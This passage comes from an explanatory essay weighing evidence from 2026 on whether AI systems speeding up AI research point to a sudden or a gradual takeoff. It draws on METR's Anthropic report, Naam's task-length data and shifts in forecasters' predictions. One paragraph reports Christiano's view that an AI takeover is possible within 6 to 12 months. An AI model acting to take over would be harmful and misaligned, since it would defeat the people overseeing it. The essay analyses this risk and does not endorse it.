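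They also consider a larger version of this problem, in which AI becomes extremely good at finding algorithms but improves much less at other valuable work. Efficiency could then accelerate without the economy accelerating to match. Mathematics and programming might leap ahead while less orderly work changed slowly. This would partly fit Wentworth's prediction about efficiency, but it would not produce the takeoff he expects to follow.

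*Lossy self-improvement*, a post on the blog Interconnects, argues that AI will become central to building AI, but that friction will limit the process, since each addition of agents and compute will bring more repetition and waste. The overall trend would then look closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve.

### METR's look inside Anthropic

In late 2026, METR published a report on AI's contribution to progress at Anthropic, based partly on data that the company hasn't released. According to the AI forecaster Eli Lifland's summary in thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

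In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the measured increase after October 2025 at 1.9 times. If AI caused 80 percent of that increase, it alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. This is much higher than Greenblatt's estimate for the start of April, although he was describing the whole field at an earlier date.

By AI Impacts' method, a year at 1.9 times the old pace counts as a jump of 0.9 years, less than the 1.5 years estimated for o1. Anthropic's gain also came over a whole year instead of a few months. METR's figures therefore show a steeper trend rather than a sudden break. Christiano predicted this kind of steeper trend, caused by AI that still needs human help.

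Noahpinion points out in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that METR used Anthropic's private capability index rather than Epoch AI's public one, so outsiders have to take much of the report on trust. Naam adds that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence.

Epoch AI's index shows no matching change. Up to September 2026, the record score was still rising by about 14 points a year, as it had since the first reasoning models. Both measurements could be correct. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders, which would raise its pace without making the record rise faster. For example, a company that starts 6 points behind and gains 20 points a year will take a year to catch a leader that gains 14.

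Researchers also disagree about what caused the acceleration in late 2025. METR was confident that it wasn't faster growth in training compute. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it, and that each unit of progress has become more expensive. Their analysis does not establish how much AI contributed.

Several forecasters nevertheless changed their minds. Lifland had expected an AI system that could take over all AI research in about 2030, but after METR's report his median was 2027. He calculated that the acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario he and colleagues published in 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario, had given such a fast acceleration only about a 4 percent chance. The blogger thezvi agrees with the direction of these changes but suspects that some people are overreacting.

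According to thezvi, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause. This doesn't mean he has accepted Wentworth's argument, because his predictions always allowed for an extremely fast takeoff, as long as weaker systems came first and had already sped up research. If he is right about the next year, whether takeoff is smooth or discontinuous will matter less to anyone trying to prepare.

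### What AI can finish without help

Naam reaches a very different conclusion using data on ordinary work inside the laboratories. In September and November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how often its AI systems succeed at tasks of different lengths, and Google published a similar chart. From these, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The 16-minute estimate includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

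Forecasters who convert index scores into METR's time horizons would expect tasks 33 times longer for OpenAI, or about nine hours, and 41 times longer for Google, or about six hours. Naam also finds that the length of task OpenAI's systems could handle grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasters would have predicted.

Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who have never seen the code before, while a company's own researchers know their code well. Wiblin suggests that someone with that experience might need only a tenth of the time. If so, the nine hours shrink to less than one, and the remaining gap is about threefold.

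An 80 percent success rate is also a demanding standard for a tool that people supervise. Suppose an AI system succeeds at half of a researcher's four-hour tasks, and the researcher can recognise a failure in 15 minutes. Checking every attempt and redoing the failures takes an average of 2 hours 15 minutes per task, which saves nearly half the researcher's time. If checking takes 2 hours 30 minutes, the average rises to 4 hours 30 minutes, which is longer than doing the task without the AI system.

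Wiblin reports a rule of thumb from METR that a model with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. A laboratory can retry the tasks that the model sometimes completes, but it still needs people for the ones that the model never completes.

Other tests of AI as a researcher have also had mixed results. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper. The paper passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference. In a 2026 study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Trehan and Chopra made four attempts at fully autonomous research and found weaknesses in both choosing what to do and carrying it out.

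Anthropic tested judgement more directly by comparing Claude's choices in AI research with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. The result matters because many forecasters think research taste is the main thing laboratories still need people for. But Anthropic ran the test itself, and the test covered choosing the next step, which is easier than choosing a research programme.

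### Whether Wentworth's condition has been met

Whether AI can already develop numerical algorithms alone and better than people, as Wentworth's prediction requires, depends on which algorithms he means.

The case that automation can produce a jump is strongest where a computer can check the answer. Greenblatt wrote in April 2026 that AI systems could often complete easily checked tasks that would take the best human experts many months, and sometimes years. The systems make many mistakes but can find and fix what isn't working. Clark adds in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI systems increasingly write the tests and check the code too.

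Patel makes the argument closest to Wentworth's. He says that AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does best, because persistence can uncover many easy discoveries. He therefore expects a similarly sudden improvement in AI's ability to improve itself.

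The comparison is less convincing for methods that a laboratory can test only by training a large model, because a system that can try a million arguments in a week can't do a million training runs in that time.

The argument that Wentworth's condition hasn't been met is that people still do much of the work. OpenAI defines its "intern" as working under human direction. At Anthropic, about three-quarters of research and development work still needed closer human involvement in August 2026. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Greenblatt saw little progress on tasks that are very hard to verify, and found that AI systems often failed when a task required new ideas.

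AI probably already meets the condition for many small, well-defined algorithms, but not for new ways of training large models. Most of a thousandfold gain would have to come from new training methods, so the events of 2026 don't refute Wentworth's argument. But they are evidence against a broad version of it, in which AI finds enormous gains as soon as it becomes better than people at writing numerical code.

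A thousandfold gain in efficiency would be hard to miss. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how capability responds to efficiency implies that a laboratory that used all of such a gain to train a better model would score about 45 points higher on Epoch AI's index. That equals more than three years of progress at the recent rate, and no model has come close to an improvement that large. A laboratory may have used a gain to save money instead, or may still be training a model with its new methods, but it would have little reason to leave most of a thousandfold advantage unused for long.

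If the condition hasn't been met, Wentworth's jump may still come. The record so far would then cover only the period before it, in which weaker systems have helped people and progress at one leading company may have doubled. That record favours Christiano, though not conclusively, because AI systems might find only the obvious improvements while people direct them, and much larger ones once they can choose what to look for.

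### Evidence that could separate the two views in 2027

The clearest evidence would be the timing and size of any further acceleration.

| What to watch | Result that would favour Wentworth | Result that would favour Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Record scores on Epoch AI's index | A rise of tens of points within a few months | A pace of 14 points a year that climbs to 20, then 30, then more |
| AI's share of research | A leap soon after AI no longer needs people | Faster progress with each increase in AI's share |
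| Training compute for a fixed level of ability | A fall of several orders of magnitude in months | A steadily faster decline |
| Distance between laboratories | One laboratory suddenly years ahead | Rivals with similar gains within months |

The third row needs information that the companies mostly keep secret. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much compute they use to train each new model, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Without the compute figures, a laboratory that bought more chips could look as if it had found a much better algorithm.

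Knowing which algorithms improve would also help. If AI greatly speeds up kernels and finished models while human researchers still devise most new training methods, the gains are probably a growth spurt. If AI repeatedly finds training methods that people had missed, and those methods keep their advantage in large models, Wentworth's stock of neglected gains becomes much more plausible.

Naam's measure could provide an earlier sign. If AI systems at OpenAI still handle only 20- or 30-minute tasks reliably at the end of 2027, they are unlikely to be running the company's research alone. If they reliably handle tasks that take several days, one of the best reasons to think Wentworth's condition hasn't been met would no longer hold.

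A slow year wouldn't necessarily favour either side. Governments or the laboratories may decide to limit progress, and local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If AI research slows because companies can't get enough chips or choose not to use them, nobody will learn how many easy improvements AI would otherwise have found.
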